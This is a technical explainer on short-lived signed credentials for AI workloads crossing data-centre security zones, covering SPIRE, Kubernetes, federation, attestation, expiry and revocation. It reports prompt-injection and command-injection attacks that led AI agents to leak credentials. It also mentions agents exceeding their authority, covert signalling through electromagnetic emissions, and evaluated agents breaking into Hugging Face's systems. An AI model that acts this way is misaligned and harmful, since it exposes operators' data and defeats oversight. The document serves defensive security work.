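# Short-lived and batched signed credentials for AI workloads that cross security zones

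## Workloads, security zones and signed credentials

A signed credential is a short piece of data that one program shows to another when it requests access. It names the program that holds it or lists what that program may do, and it carries the digital signature of an issuer, a service that the receiving program trusts. Operators of AI data centres can use these credentials to control which training jobs, chatbots and AI agents reach which data. The damage that a stolen or misused credential can do and the cost of running the system both depend partly on how long each credential lasts and whether the issuer hands credentials out singly or in batches.

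### AI workloads and why they cross zones

A workload is a running piece of software that acts under its own identity. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises internet protocols. It distinguishes the workload, a logical entity, from its instances, the copies running at a given moment. An instance may exist for a fraction of a second to answer one request, or it may run for months. The draft's examples of long-running instances include machine learning training jobs.

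Most AI workloads need data or services from other machines. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divide an AI data centre into four zones. The Computing Zone contains the processors that train and run models, and the Data Storage Zone holds the datasets. The Access Zone connects to users and outside networks. The Management Zone handles scheduling, identity management and monitoring. A training job in the Computing Zone reads its data from storage in large batches and frequently writes back checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. An inference service, which runs a finished model for users, must first load the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). It then receives requests through a gateway in the Access Zone, may look up company documents on another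 system, and returns its results by the same route. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps, calls tools as it works, and any of them may be on yet another system.

These four zones group machines by function. In the stricter sense, a security zone is a part of a system whose members share one set of trust and access rules, which is very nearly what Salowey and colleagues call a "trust domain". One company can run several such zones. A storage cluster becomes its own security zone only when the operator sets separate rules for it and enforces them at its border. Every request from a training job to that cluster then crosses a zone border.

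### Zoning in the SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first draft published in May, takes zoning much further. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, defined Security Level 5 in a 2024 report as protection that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most capable state attackers. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that developers could still reach this level by 2028 or 2029. It is a proposal, and Guo and Tomlinson, writing in July, found no established standards for the security of AI data centres. NIST (2026) did list a talk on the draft, by Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, on a workshop agenda that month.

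The outermost unit is the Red Zone, a physically hardened and electromagnetically shielded space. Every system with network access to protected information must be inside one. A Black Zone may occupy the same building but has no network path to that information. The SL5 Network runs inside the Red Zones and may link several sites over encrypted lines. It is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. Data from outside enters through a physically separate staging area, where automated screening must clear it before it moves on.

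The Weight Enclaves, within the SL5 Network, contain the systems that need direct access to model weights for training, inference, fine-tuning or the study of a model's internals. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network link joins one enclave directly to another. Only tested and signed code may run there. Experiments that AI models write and execute themselves belong outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges. The draft also calls the enclaves "air-gapped", which is a little confusing because it allows the rest of the SL5 Network, under tight control, to deploy code to them and call their services through managed interfaces.

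The most distinctive part of that control is a hardware limit on how much data can leave an enclave per second. The draft sets no figure, but if, for illustration, the limit were one megabit per second, copying out one terabyte of weights would take eight million seconds, or about 93 days. The same limit would allow 125,000 bytes of text per second, roughly 20,000 English words, which is enough for many answers. The method depends on the model being far larger than the outputs that legitimately need to leave, and the draft calls for other controls where this does not hold. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.

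A bandwidth limit applies regardless of who sends the data, so it cannot distinguish a workload that should receive an answer from one that should not. That requires evidence of identity at the border. The SL5 draft contains little on identifying software. Its one control on identification and authentication covers AI accelerators, the specialised chips in the enclaves, which must prove their identity and configuration with keys built into the hardware.

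### What a signed credential contains

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The issuer keeps the private key, called the signing key, and distributes the public key. The issuer computes a signature from the signing key and a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one character of the message is changed, and nobody can feasibly compute a valid signature without the signing key. The receiving service can therefore check a credential without contacting the issuer or storing a secret that a thief could use to forge one. However, anyone who steals the signing key can make valid credentials in any workload's name.

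Campbell, Salowey and colleagues (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Credentials*, a companion draft, print a sample identity token that shows most of the parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the sample token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The workload that holds the credential | One workload, named together with its trust domain |
| Expiry | The time after which no service should accept it | 16:35:10 GMT on 24 April 2025, exactly one hour after issue |
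| Token identifier | A unique label, useful for audit or revocation | A random string (optional) |
| Public key | The workload's own key, separate from the issuer's | One key, with the algorithm that the workload must use |
| Audience | The service that alone should accept the credential | Absent |
| Scope | The actions and resources that the credential permits | Absent |
| Signature | The issuer's proof that all of the above is genuine | Made with an issuer key labelled "June 5" |

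This token has no audience or scope because it is a general-purpose identity token. It establishes which workload is calling, and the receiving service decides separately what to allow. Credentials that grant access usually include both an audience and a scope. For example, if a token's audience is the dataset service and its scope is "read, one folder", the weight store should reject it, and the dataset service should refuse any delete request that relies on it. Salowey and colleagues warn against confusing identification with authorization, because a valid credential does not imply permission to use every resource in the trust domain.

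To check the sample token, the receiving service reads the trust domain from the subject and looks up the public keys that its operator configured for that domain in advance. It must not simply fetch keys from an address given in the token, because an attacker could set up their own issuer and point to it. The service picks the key whose label matches the one in the token, verifies the signature and compares the expiry with its clock. Then it requires proof that the caller holds the private key that goes with the public key in the token. It considers what the caller is permitted to do only after these checks pass.

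A static API key is much simpler. It is a long random string that a service gives to a customer or program. The string contains no subject, audience, scope or expiry. Many services record such limits in their own databases, but another service that receives the string can't determine them without access to the issuer's database. By default, the key works until someone cancels it. Salowey and colleagues therefore want long-running workloads to be able to renew their credentials without depending on "long-lived static secrets".

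### Bearer and sender-constrained credentials

An API key is also a bearer credential, which means it works for anyone who holds a copy. A signed token can have the same defect, because the signature prevents forgery but not copying. Bearer tokens are sent with every request, and Salowey and colleagues point out that applications may write them to logs, which other systems with weaker access controls can then read.

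A sender-constrained credential works only with a private key that the workload holds. Each time the workload presents the credential, it uses this key to sign a short proof, ideally tied to a particular receiving service or even a particular transaction. The service checks the proof against the public key inside the credential. The workload never sends the private key, so a credential copied from a log file is useless on its own. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Lodderstedt, Jones, Waite and colleagues, 2023) specifies such a method for OAuth, a widely used framework for granting access by token. Campbell and colleagues forbid using their identity token as a bearer token.

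An attacker who captures both a token and a fresh proof, perhaps at an intermediate server that decrypts the traffic, can still replay the pair while the proof is valid. Campbell and colleagues therefore want proofs to last only minutes and receiving services to reject any proof they have already seen. The constraint gives no protection if the attacker has stolen the private key or can make the workload use it.

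### Two ways a workload goes wrong

AI workloads take in software packages, training data and text from outside, and an attacker can use any of these to take control. Guo and Tomlinson cite two software attacks. In December 2022, attackers targeted the machine learning framework PyTorch with a malicious dependency called "torchtriton", and in 2024 a criminal group poisoned code repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code. Training data can contain a hidden backdoor. Text can carry a prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a model's input that override the operator's. The SL5 draft classes all hostile model inputs as malicious code and requires screening for them, though it acknowledges that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

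An attacker can benefit from controlling only part of a workload. Salowey and colleagues give the example of server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outside attacker make a workload send requests the attacker chooses while the rest of it runs normally. The attacker does this without ever seeing the private key.

The other possibility is that an AI agent itself may go beyond what its operator authorised, with no outsider involved. For example, it might use a credential it holds for one task to open files that belong to another. Guo and Tomlinson count agents among a data centre's potential "insiders" because they act autonomously. The SL5 draft requires shielded racks in the enclaves partly because an advanced model might modulate a machine's electromagnetic emissions to communicate covertly. Salowey and colleagues treat an agent as a workload with delegated authority. They say it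 should stay within the limits of the person or service it acts for, and operators should be able to tell its autonomous actions from delegated ones, for example through separate identities or token scopes. A later section covers the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Credential checks at the border between two zones cannot distinguish a hijacked workload from a disobedient one, because they do not show why the workload sent the request. In both cases the signature is genuine, the credential has not expired, and the workload can produce the proof of possession because it is the workload that the credential names. Narrow scope and early expiry restrict both cases equally. Sender-constraint hinders an outsider who tries to use a copied credential from another machine, but it does not hinder an agent that misuses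 its own credential, because the agent already has the key.

### An example with 10,000 workloads

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 AI workloads, counting each running copy of a training job, inference service or agent as one workload. They all run in one security zone and regularly call services in another. An issuer, such as the open-source software SPIRE, gives each workload a credential that lasts one hour. This lifetime matches the sample token's and is at the short end of the "order of hours" that Campbell and colleagues suggest. Each workload fetches a new credential when its current one is 30 minutes old.

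The issuer then signs 20,000 credentials an hour, or 480,000 a day, twice as many as if every workload waited for its credential to expire. If the renewals are spread evenly, the issuer signs between five and six credentials a second. Campbell and colleagues also recommend a fresh key pair for each new credential, so the workload or the platform beneath it must generate key pairs at the same rate.

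In return, a workload whose renewal fails has 30 minutes to try again before it loses access. Early renewal also means that, in steady running, each workload has two valid credentials at almost any moment, because a new credential does not cancel the old one, which stays valid for its remaining half hour. With 10,000 workloads, the receiving zone would accept 20,000 credentials.

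## How a workload proves what it is and receives a credential

A new workload has no credential, so it must prove what it is in some other way before an issuer will sign one. Issuers rely on evidence, called attestation, from a source that already has information about the workload, such as the cloud provider that started its machine or the operating system that runs its process. They don't give every workload a password because that would bring back the static secrets that signed credentials should replace. Issuing systems differ mainly in which sources of attestation they accept.

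### Issuance in SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of open standards for naming workloads and for the credentials that carry those names. SPIRE is the project's own issuing software. The SPIRE server signs credentials, and a SPIRE agent on every machine, or node, deals with the workloads there. (A SPIRE agent is ordinary system software with no AI in it.)

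An operator first tells the server which workloads to expect. In the scheme that SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* sets out, each registration entry contains the workload's name, a "parent", which is usually the node where the workload may run, and one or more selectors. A selector is a property of the process, such as its Linux user or its container image, and a process must match every selector in the entry. Issuance then takes five steps:

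1. The SPIRE agent starts and sends the server evidence about its node. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), this can be an identity document that AWS has signed for that virtual machine. If nothing better is available, an administrator can generate a join token, a one-time password that expires after ten minutes by default.
2. The server checks the evidence and signs a certificate for the SPIRE agent itself. The agent uses this certificate to fetch the registration entries for its node, generates a key pair for each entry and asks the server to sign the matching certificates. By default it does so before any workload has asked.
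3. A workload connects to the SPIRE agent through a local socket, a channel that only programs on the same machine can use. It presents no password. The agent asks the operating system which process has connected and looks up that process's properties.
4. The agent compares the properties with the selectors. If they match, it hands over the certificate, the private key and a trust bundle, the set of public keys for checking other workloads' credentials.
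5. When about half of the certificate's lifetime has passed, the agent obtains a replacement and sends it over the same socket.

The certificate uses the X.509 format, as website certificates do. Two workloads with these certificates can open an encrypted connection in which each proves that it holds its private key, so the certificates are sender-constrained. SPIRE also issues JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), short signed texts that a workload sends with a request. They are useful where an intermediate server ends the encrypted connection, but SPIFFE's JWTs are bearer credentials, which probably explains why they expire so much sooner than the certificates. SPIRE also has an experimental setting for the sender-constrained identity token from the draft by Campbell and colleagues.

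| Item | SPIRE's default lifetime |
|---|---|
| X.509 certificate for a workload | 1 hour |
| X.509 certificate for a SPIRE agent | Same as for a workload |
| JWT for a workload | 5 minutes |
| The server's signing key | 24 hours |
| Join token | 10 minutes |

An operator who keeps the X.509 default therefore gets the pattern in the running example. If all 10,000 workloads instead kept a five-minute JWT fresh in the same way, the server would sign 240,000 tokens an hour, or about 67 a second, rather than 20,000 certificates an hour.

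### Kubernetes, instance metadata and outside identity providers

Many operators never install SPIRE because their platform already issues credentials. Kubernetes, the most common software for running containers on groups of machines, gives a token to each pod (one or more containers that run together). *A Multi-Cloud Framework for Zero-Trust Workload Authentication* (Deochake, Murphy and Gearheart, 2025) explains the process. The pod's configuration specifies the token's audience and lifetime. A Kubernetes program on the node requests the token from the cluster's central server, which signs it as a JWT, and the program then places it in a file that the pod can read. The token names the individual pod and the pod's service account, which is its identity within the cluster.

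The token's signature covers the pod's identifier, but the token is still a bearer credential, so anyone who copies the file can use it. Deochake and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the protection when they describe the token as cryptographically bound to the pod. Kubernetes rejects the token once the pod is gone, but an outside service that checks only the signature and expiry will accept it until it expires.

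Cloud providers offer an even simpler method, the instance metadata service. A program on a virtual machine sends a request to a fixed local address and receives temporary credentials for the role (a named set of permissions) that the operator assigned to the machine. The service identifies the machine but not the program, so every process that can reach the address gets the same credentials. AWS's original version answered any simple request, so attackers could often exploit it through server-side request forgery. The second version requires the caller to obtain a session token first and send it in a header, which most forgery flaws do not allow. Neither version protects against code already running on the machine.

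With federation, a cloud accepts identities from an outside issuer. An administrator configures the cloud once to trust that issuer, for example a particular Kubernetes cluster. A workload then sends its Kubernetes token to the cloud's token service, which checks the signature, audience and subject against the configured policy and returns temporary cloud credentials. The workload uses those credentials to access the data.

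| Route | What the issuer checks | Who else could obtain the credential |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRE | Evidence about the node, then the properties of the process | Anyone who controls the node |
| Kubernetes token | The cluster's own record of the pod | Anyone who can read the file |
| Instance metadata | Which machine the request comes from | Any process that can reach the local address |
| Federation | A token from another issuer | Anyone who holds that first token before it expires |

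### A deployment across three clouds

Deochake and colleagues used federation at SentinelOne, a security company with more than 100 Kubernetes clusters spread over AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Their design removes the need for the thousands of static credentials, such as AWS user keys and Google service-account keys, that gave workloads in one cloud access to another. In the example configuration, a workload in a Google cluster requests a one-hour token whose audience is AWS's token service. The AWS role accepts the token only if its subject is one named service account, so another workload in the same cluster cannot use that role. The team chose this approach over SPIFFE because all the major clouds support it natively and it needs no additional agents.

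They report that the average credential lifetime fell from months or years with static keys to under 60 minutes. Setting up access between clouds took minutes instead of days, and they estimate that checking access controls for an audit took 80% less effort. These are the implementers' own figures, and they don't explain how they measured them. They also write that the framework "enables" the removal of the old keys, but don't say how many are gone. The deployment is good evidence that a large company can run such a system across three clouds, but weaker evidence that the system improves security, because the paper gives no incident data from before or after the change.

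The paper estimates the security benefit with a formula in which risk is proportional to the number of credentials, multiplied by their lifetime and by the damage each can do. Deochake and colleagues conclude that the new system reduces risk by several orders of magnitude, partly because credentials have a much shorter lifetime. But the number of credentials rises as the lifetime falls. If each of 10,000 workloads has one key that lasts a year, the first two terms multiply to 87.6 million credential-hours. If each workload instead receives a new one-hour credential every hour, the year's total is 87.6 million credentials and the product is the same. If the one-hour credentials are renewed every 30 minutes, the product doubles.

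Short lifetimes still help, because a copy of a credential that an attacker finds in an old log will usually have expired. The formula does not capture this benefit, which the next section examines. Under the formula, the reduction has to come from narrower permissions.

### What hardware attestation adds

A join token or a certificate on disk shows only that someone has a copy of it. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers, can give better evidence because it generates private keys that never leave the chip. SPIRE's TPM method relies on a device certificate that the manufacturer or operator has set up in advance. The SPIRE server sends a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the server checks the signature against the certificate. An attacker who copies the machine's disk still cannot impersonate the machine from another computer.

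This proves which machine is making the request but not that its software is intact. To show that too, the chip can record a fingerprint of each program that loads as the machine starts, then sign the list so that the issuer can compare it with an approved one. With confidential computing, the processor also encrypts the memory of a virtual machine and signs a fingerprint of what it loaded there, so that even an administrator of the physical host should be unable to read the keys. The SL5 draft similarly requires AI accelerators to prove their configuration. According to SPIFFE's descriptions, none of SPIRE's nine built-in methods for checking a node covers confidential computing or a signed list of software, so an operator who wants either would have to add a plugin.

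These fingerprints describe the software as it was when it loaded. If an AI agent later reads a document containing a malicious instruction, every fingerprint still matches the approved list.

### Control of a node

The SPIRE agent trusts the operating system's description of the process at the other end of the socket. An attacker with full administrative control of the node can get the credentials of every workload on it, either by falsifying that description or by reading the private keys from the agent's memory.

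How far the damage spreads depends on the registration entries. Suppose the 10,000 workloads run on 200 machines, 50 to each. If every entry names a single node as its parent, an attacker who takes over one machine obtains 50 of the 10,000 identities. But operators often want a scheduler to be able to move workloads to any free machine, so SPIRE lets them register a group of nodes as a common parent. Every SPIRE agent in the group can then request the credentials for every entry under that parent. In the worst case, one compromised machine yields all 10,000 identities. An operator worried about node takeover probably gains more from narrowing these groups, or from putting the most sensitive workloads on dedicated machines, than from shortening an already short credential lifetime.

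Once the operator notices, they can ban the node's SPIRE agent, and the server will reject its requests. Certificates the attacker already holds stay valid until they expire.

### Code inside an AI agent

An attacker who can run code inside one workload doesn't need control of the whole node. AI agents make this easier than most software does because many run code in normal operation. In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust published research on a flaw in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for building and running AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that the flaw was in a helper function that installs software packages in the sandbox where an agent's code runs. A crafted package name could get past the function's checks and run as a command. If the customer had given the sandbox a role, the command could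 read that role's temporary credentials.

The attack worked only if the attacker could influence the package name, the customer had a vulnerable version of the software, and the sandbox had a role. The name could come from a document the agent had read. AWS released a first fix in April and a second in July, after BeyondTrust's researcher bypassed the first, according to Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took to Reach an AI Agent's AWS Credentials*. AWS tells customers who cannot upgrade to keep untrusted or model-generated input away from the function.

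AWS gave the correct credentials to the correct sandbox, and the sandbox's isolation held, but the attacker's code was running inside it. Such code can request new credentials whenever the old ones expire, so a short lifetime helps only after the operator has removed the code. BeyondTrust also warned that the attacker's activity could look in AWS's logs like the application's normal activity. It advised customers to give the sandbox no role if its code needs no AWS access, and otherwise to keep the role's permissions narrow.

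Another security firm, Zenity Labs, had found a separate route to credentials in earlier versions of the same service. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* describes how a single prompt could make an agent request its own credentials from AWS's older metadata service and pass them to the attacker. The default role was so broad that these credentials gave access to other agents in the same account and region, including their source code and stored conversations. Zenity told AWS in December 2025. AWS had moved AgentCore entirely to the newer metadata service by February 2026, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September. During those seven months, the role's permissions still mattered if someone found another way to get the credentials, as BeyondTrust did for sandboxes with a role.

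SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that BeyondTrust had found a comparable flaw outside AWS, in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A command placed in the name of a code branch could have exposed the short-lived tokens Codex uses to sign in to GitHub.

One remedy is to keep credentials out of the agent's environment. A program outside the sandbox can hold the credential and add it to approved requests as they leave. The agent's code then has no credential to steal, though it can still send harmful requests through the program.

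### Theft of the signing key

All of the attacks above yield credentials for workloads that the attacker has reached in some way. Someone who steals the issuer's signing key can forge credentials without a workload or attestation, and can set any expiry. A one-hour lifetime doesn't limit the thief, who can sign a new credential every hour. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face also involved forged tokens.

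After such a theft, the relevant lifetime is the signing key's. With SPIRE's defaults, a thief who copies the key just after its creation could forge certificates for up to 24 hours, whereas a stolen workload certificate works for at most one hour. A forged X.509 certificate stops working when the issuer's certificate expires, even if the thief gave it a later expiry date. A JWT has no such certificate chain, so receiving services may keep accepting forged tokens until their trust bundles no longer contain the stolen key's public half.

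Operators can make the key harder to steal by keeping it in hardware. SPIRE can store its signing keys in memory, on disk, or in an external service such as AWS's key management service, which holds keys in tamper-resistant modules and returns only signatures. With the external service, an intruder who takes over the SPIRE server can still request signatures but can't copy the key, so the forging stops when the operator cuts off the server's access to the external service. Anything the intruder has already signed remains a problem, which receiving services can limit by rejecting credentials with suspiciously long lifetimes.

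Operators can also divide the issuer in two. A root authority, whose key stays offline or in hardware, signs a certificate for an intermediate issuer, and the intermediate signs the workloads' credentials. If a thief takes the intermediate's key, the operator can create a new intermediate without changing the root key that every receiving service trusts. However, unless those services check for revocation, they will accept credentials signed with the stolen key until the intermediate's certificate expires, so that certificate should also be short-lived. According to SPIRE's code documentation on pkg.go.dev, the lifetime setting for its signing certificate applies only when the server signs that certificate itself. If a company's existing authority signs it, that authority sets the lifetime, so an operator could have "24h" in the configuration file and an intermediate that lasts a year.

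Regular rotation limits how long a stolen key is useful, but only if the thief has lost access to the server. Otherwise they can steal the next key as well. After a known theft, the operator has to quickly create a new key, distribute its public half to every receiving service, reissue all 10,000 credentials and only then remove the old public key, because removing it first would cut off every workload at once. Signing should not be the slowest step. SPIRE accepts up to 500 signing requests a second from each network address by default, so reissuing 10,000 certificates would take about 20 seconds even if all the requests came through one address. Reaching every receiving service is likely to take longer, and the thief can use the old key until that is done.

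### Software identity and an agent's intent

Even if issuance works perfectly, SPIFFE identifies a piece of software, while the danger of an AI agent lies in what it decides to do. Two copies of an agent with the same code and certificate may be working for different people on very different tasks. No form of attestation discussed here addresses this problem.

Operators can avoid shared identities by choosing more specific selectors, since these determine how specific a SPIFFE identity is. If the only selector is the container image, 500 copies of one agent will share a name. Operators will not be able to tell from the logs which copy did what, and blocking the name will stop all 500. Selectors that include the pod or its service account can separate them. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview in which AWS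 also gives distinct identities to agents that share one role. Customers can use these identities in access rules and trace actions to individual workloads in AWS's log.

A separate identity for each copy still does not identify the person the agent is acting for. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) demonstrates how to add that person's identity in a second credential. SPIRE gives a one-hour certificate to the service that runs the agents, and a separate JWT names both the agent and the user who delegated the task. The same container image runs under several names, such as "summarizer-hr" and "summarizer-tech", and a central policy lists what each name may read. An agent can read only what both the policy and the user's own permissions allow. Alice, who belongs to engineering and finance, can have "summarizer-tech" read a finance document for her. If she picks "summarizer-hr",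 which may read only personnel files, the agent can't read anything for her.

Red Hat notes that a compromised service cannot forge the JWT and that a stolen JWT is not enough without a service's certificate. But an attacker who takes over the service that runs the agents would have both its certificate and the JWT of every user who sends it a task. That service is the obvious target because all the agents in this design sit behind it. Kagenti, the open-source tool that manages agents in the demonstration, can give the agents their own certificates where the deployment allows.

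The larger point about intent calls for limits that hold whatever the agent intends. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes AWS's version. Each request carries the employee's department in a signed token, and the database or sales system behind the agent uses it to decide which records to return, "regardless of what the agent asks for". A salesperson's agent that is manipulated by a prompt injection still cannot read finance records, but it can misuse anything the salesperson is allowed to see or change. AWS notes that document collections are an exception in its example, with departments separated by a filter at the application level. It recommends separate collections with their own access policies where customers need stricter isolation.

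## What expiry limits after a theft

A thief can use a stolen credential only for what the workload is permitted to do, and only until the credential expires. How long the thief has access depends on how old the credential was when they copied it and whether they can also steal its replacement.

### The exposure window of a copied credential

The exposure window is the time during which an attacker can use what they stole. Suppose every credential has a lifetime T, and each workload replaces its credential once a fraction f of that lifetime has passed. In the running example, T is 60 minutes and f is one half, so the workload's current credential is never older than fT, or 30 minutes. A thief who copies it at a random moment is equally likely to catch it at any age from zero to fT. The time left is therefore spread evenly between (1 − f)T and T, with an average of

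T − fT/2 = T(1 − f/2).

In the example, the thief gets between 30 and 60 minutes, and 45 minutes on average.

The lifetime matters more than the moment of renewal. Halving T halves the window, whereas changing f can only move the average between T/2 and T. Renewing after 54 minutes would make the average 33 minutes, and renewing after 15 would make it 52.5. Operators who renew early to tolerate network faults give thieves slightly more time, but the added reliability is probably worth it.

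This calculation assumes that the thief takes the current credential directly from the workload. Short lifetimes help most with copies in logs and backups, which are usually much older. One workload in the example receives 17,520 credentials in a year. If it wrote them all to a log and an attacker read the whole file, only the last two would still work. If the workload used a single one-year key instead, any copy in the log would still work.

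Some common practices give a thief more time than the formula allows. Receiving services usually tolerate clock differences of a few minutes, and a five-minute tolerance doubles the maximum life of a five-minute token. Many services check a certificate only when a connection opens, so a connection can outlast the certificate unless the service closes it. A workload that stores a batch of credentials for later use also gives a thief more time.

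### Attackers who stay in the workload

An attacker who controls the workload doesn't need to make a copy last, because they can use each renewed credential as it arrives. If the operator detects and removes them after time D, and they take a copy of the current credential as they leave, the average window is

D + T(1 − f/2).

The table applies both formulas to three lifetimes, with renewal always at the halfway point.

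| Lifetime | Average window for one stolen copy | Average window if the attacker stays for three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 18 hours | 21 days and 18 hours |
| 1 hour | 45 minutes | 21 days and 45 minutes |
| 5 minutes | Just under 4 minutes | 21 days and 4 minutes |

Cutting a credential's lifetime from one day to five minutes reduces how long a stolen copy works by a factor of almost 300, but it shortens the three-week intrusion by only about 3.5%. Only faster detection would shorten the intrusion substantially.

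An attacker may also use a short-lived credential to create a long-lived one. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes an example from October 2026. A group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state obtained credentials belonging to cloud applications from ConnectWise, a company that makes software for IT providers. It used them to try to sign in to the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. At one organisation, the security firm Huntress saw an application give itself the top administrator role, and the intruders also planted new secrets set to expire in 2028. After that, the original credential's lifetime no longer mattered, and D in the formula runs until the operator has also found every planted credential.

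Narrow scope is the better defence here. A training job that reads datasets does not need to create credentials or assign roles. If its credential permits neither, a thief can't use it to set up access that lasts after it expires.

### Expiry and revocation

An issuer can also declare a credential invalid before it expires. Traditionally, it publishes a certificate revocation list, a signed file with the serial numbers of cancelled certificates, which receiving services download at intervals. A service can instead check one certificate at a time online, usually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The answer is signed and stays usable for a set period, so the service can store it. The equivalent for OAuth tokens is token introspection. The receiving service sends the token to the issuer, which replies that it is active or inactive.

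| Method | What the receiving service needs | How long a stolen credential keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A reasonably accurate clock | Until the end of its lifetime, even if nobody notices the theft |
| Revocation list | Regular downloads of the list | Until someone notices and revokes it, plus the wait for the next download |
| Online status check | A connection to the status server, or a recent stored answer | Until someone notices and revokes it, plus the remaining life of any stored answer |
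| Token introspection | A connection to the issuer, or a recent stored answer | Until someone notices and revokes it, plus any storage time |

Introspection without stored answers cuts off a revoked token fastest, but it makes every crossing depend on the issuer. If each of the 10,000 workloads sent one request a second, the issuer would have to answer 10,000 queries a second, while renewal requires five or six signatures a second. If the receiving service stored each answer for a minute, the load would fall to about 167 queries a second (assuming one token per workload), but a revoked token could work for up to a minute after revocation.

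The operator also has to decide what the receiving service should do when it gets no answer. If it rejects the request, a broken link stops all work between the two zones. If it accepts, an attacker who can block the link can also block the revocation. Expiry avoids this choice because the service can check whether a credential is too old without receiving a message.

Revocation takes time even when one company runs both the issuer and the receiving servers. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured this for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials, he created a Google API key, deleted it, then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for nearly 8 to nearly 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.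 Google's console had meanwhile displayed a message that the key could no longer be used.

Leon attributes the delay to the deletion spreading gradually across Google's servers. Google's service-account keys stopped working after about five seconds and its newer Gemini keys after about a minute, so the company's size doesn't make the longer delay unavoidable. Google first declined to fix the problem, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Leon's sample is small, and an attacker sending more requests might be able to reach a server that still accepts the deleted key for longer than he did. Even a short delay can be serious, because another researcher, Eduard Agavriloae, had found that deleted AWS keys worked for about four seconds, which was long enough to create new credentials.

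If credentials last 15 minutes and workloads renew them halfway through, a stolen copy works for at most 15 minutes, even if the operator never notices the theft. That limit is shorter than the median delay Leon measured for Google's API keys. With the one-hour credentials of the running example, quick revocation still helps. If the operator notices a theft after ten minutes and revocation takes another 16, the stolen copy works for roughly 26 minutes on average instead of 45.

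Short lifetimes also make it easier to remove a known attacker. The operator tells the issuer to refuse the workload's next renewal and waits for its existing credentials to expire, which takes at most an hour in the example. Only the issuer has to receive this order, whereas revoking a one-year credential would require notifying every service that might accept it. Refusing renewal does not stop someone who has stolen the issuer's signing key.

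### The argument for short-lived certificates

In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), Ronald Rivest argued for relying on recently issued certificates instead of revocation lists. The party that accepts a certificate bears the risk if it is out of date, so he thought that party should decide how recent the evidence that it is still valid must be. With revocation lists, the issuer decides instead. If it publishes a list once a week, a service can't get anything fresher. Rivest also thought the certificate's holder should supply the evidence, since the holder wants the transaction to go through. The simplest evidence is a recently issued certificate, so a service that wants proof no more than an hour old can ask for a certificate issued within the last hour.

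Rivest treated stolen keys as a separate problem, because a recent certificate shows only that the issuer was willing to sign when it was issued, and the issuer may not have known about a theft. He proposed services that would collect and distribute reports of compromised keys. In *A Response to "Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?"* (2000), McDaniel and Rubin argued that some of his objections to revocation lists depended on the setting, and that lists are the most efficient method in some environments. A closed data centre with a few hundred receiving services and a reliable internal network might be one such environment.

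*Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, 2012) made a more practical case for certificates that last about four days, roughly as long as browsers kept a stored OCSP answer. Browsers that got no answer from an OCSP server generally connected anyway. To use a stolen website key, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's traffic, and can then get past the check by blocking the OCSP request. With four-day certificates, a stolen key would stay usable for about as long as with working OCSP, but an attacker would gain nothing by blocking a message, because browsers already refuse expired certificates.

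The public web has since moved a long way in this direction. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free website certificates, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. In January 2026 it made 160-hour certificates generally available. These last just over six days and carry no revocation information. For ordinary certificates, the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, has scheduled cuts to the maximum lifetime. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

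A six-day lifetime would be too long for most AI workload credentials. Someone who steals a workload's credential and key can often start sending requests immediately, whereas someone who steals a website's key still has to get between the site and its visitors. Workloads can also renew far more often than most websites because they do so over an internal network, from an issuer that the operator controls.

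### AI agents that search for leaked secrets

A fast attacker can do a lot in 45 minutes. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents plan and carry out penetration tests. The agents searched GitHub for the secrets that applications use to obtain OAuth tokens, then used those applications' access inside the organisations that owned them.

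In the fastest case, described in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an agent found a leaked secret on public GitHub and used it to sign in to Microsoft's identity service as the application. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where customers keep passwords and keys. A batch of its requests had failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but the agent corrected the error and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

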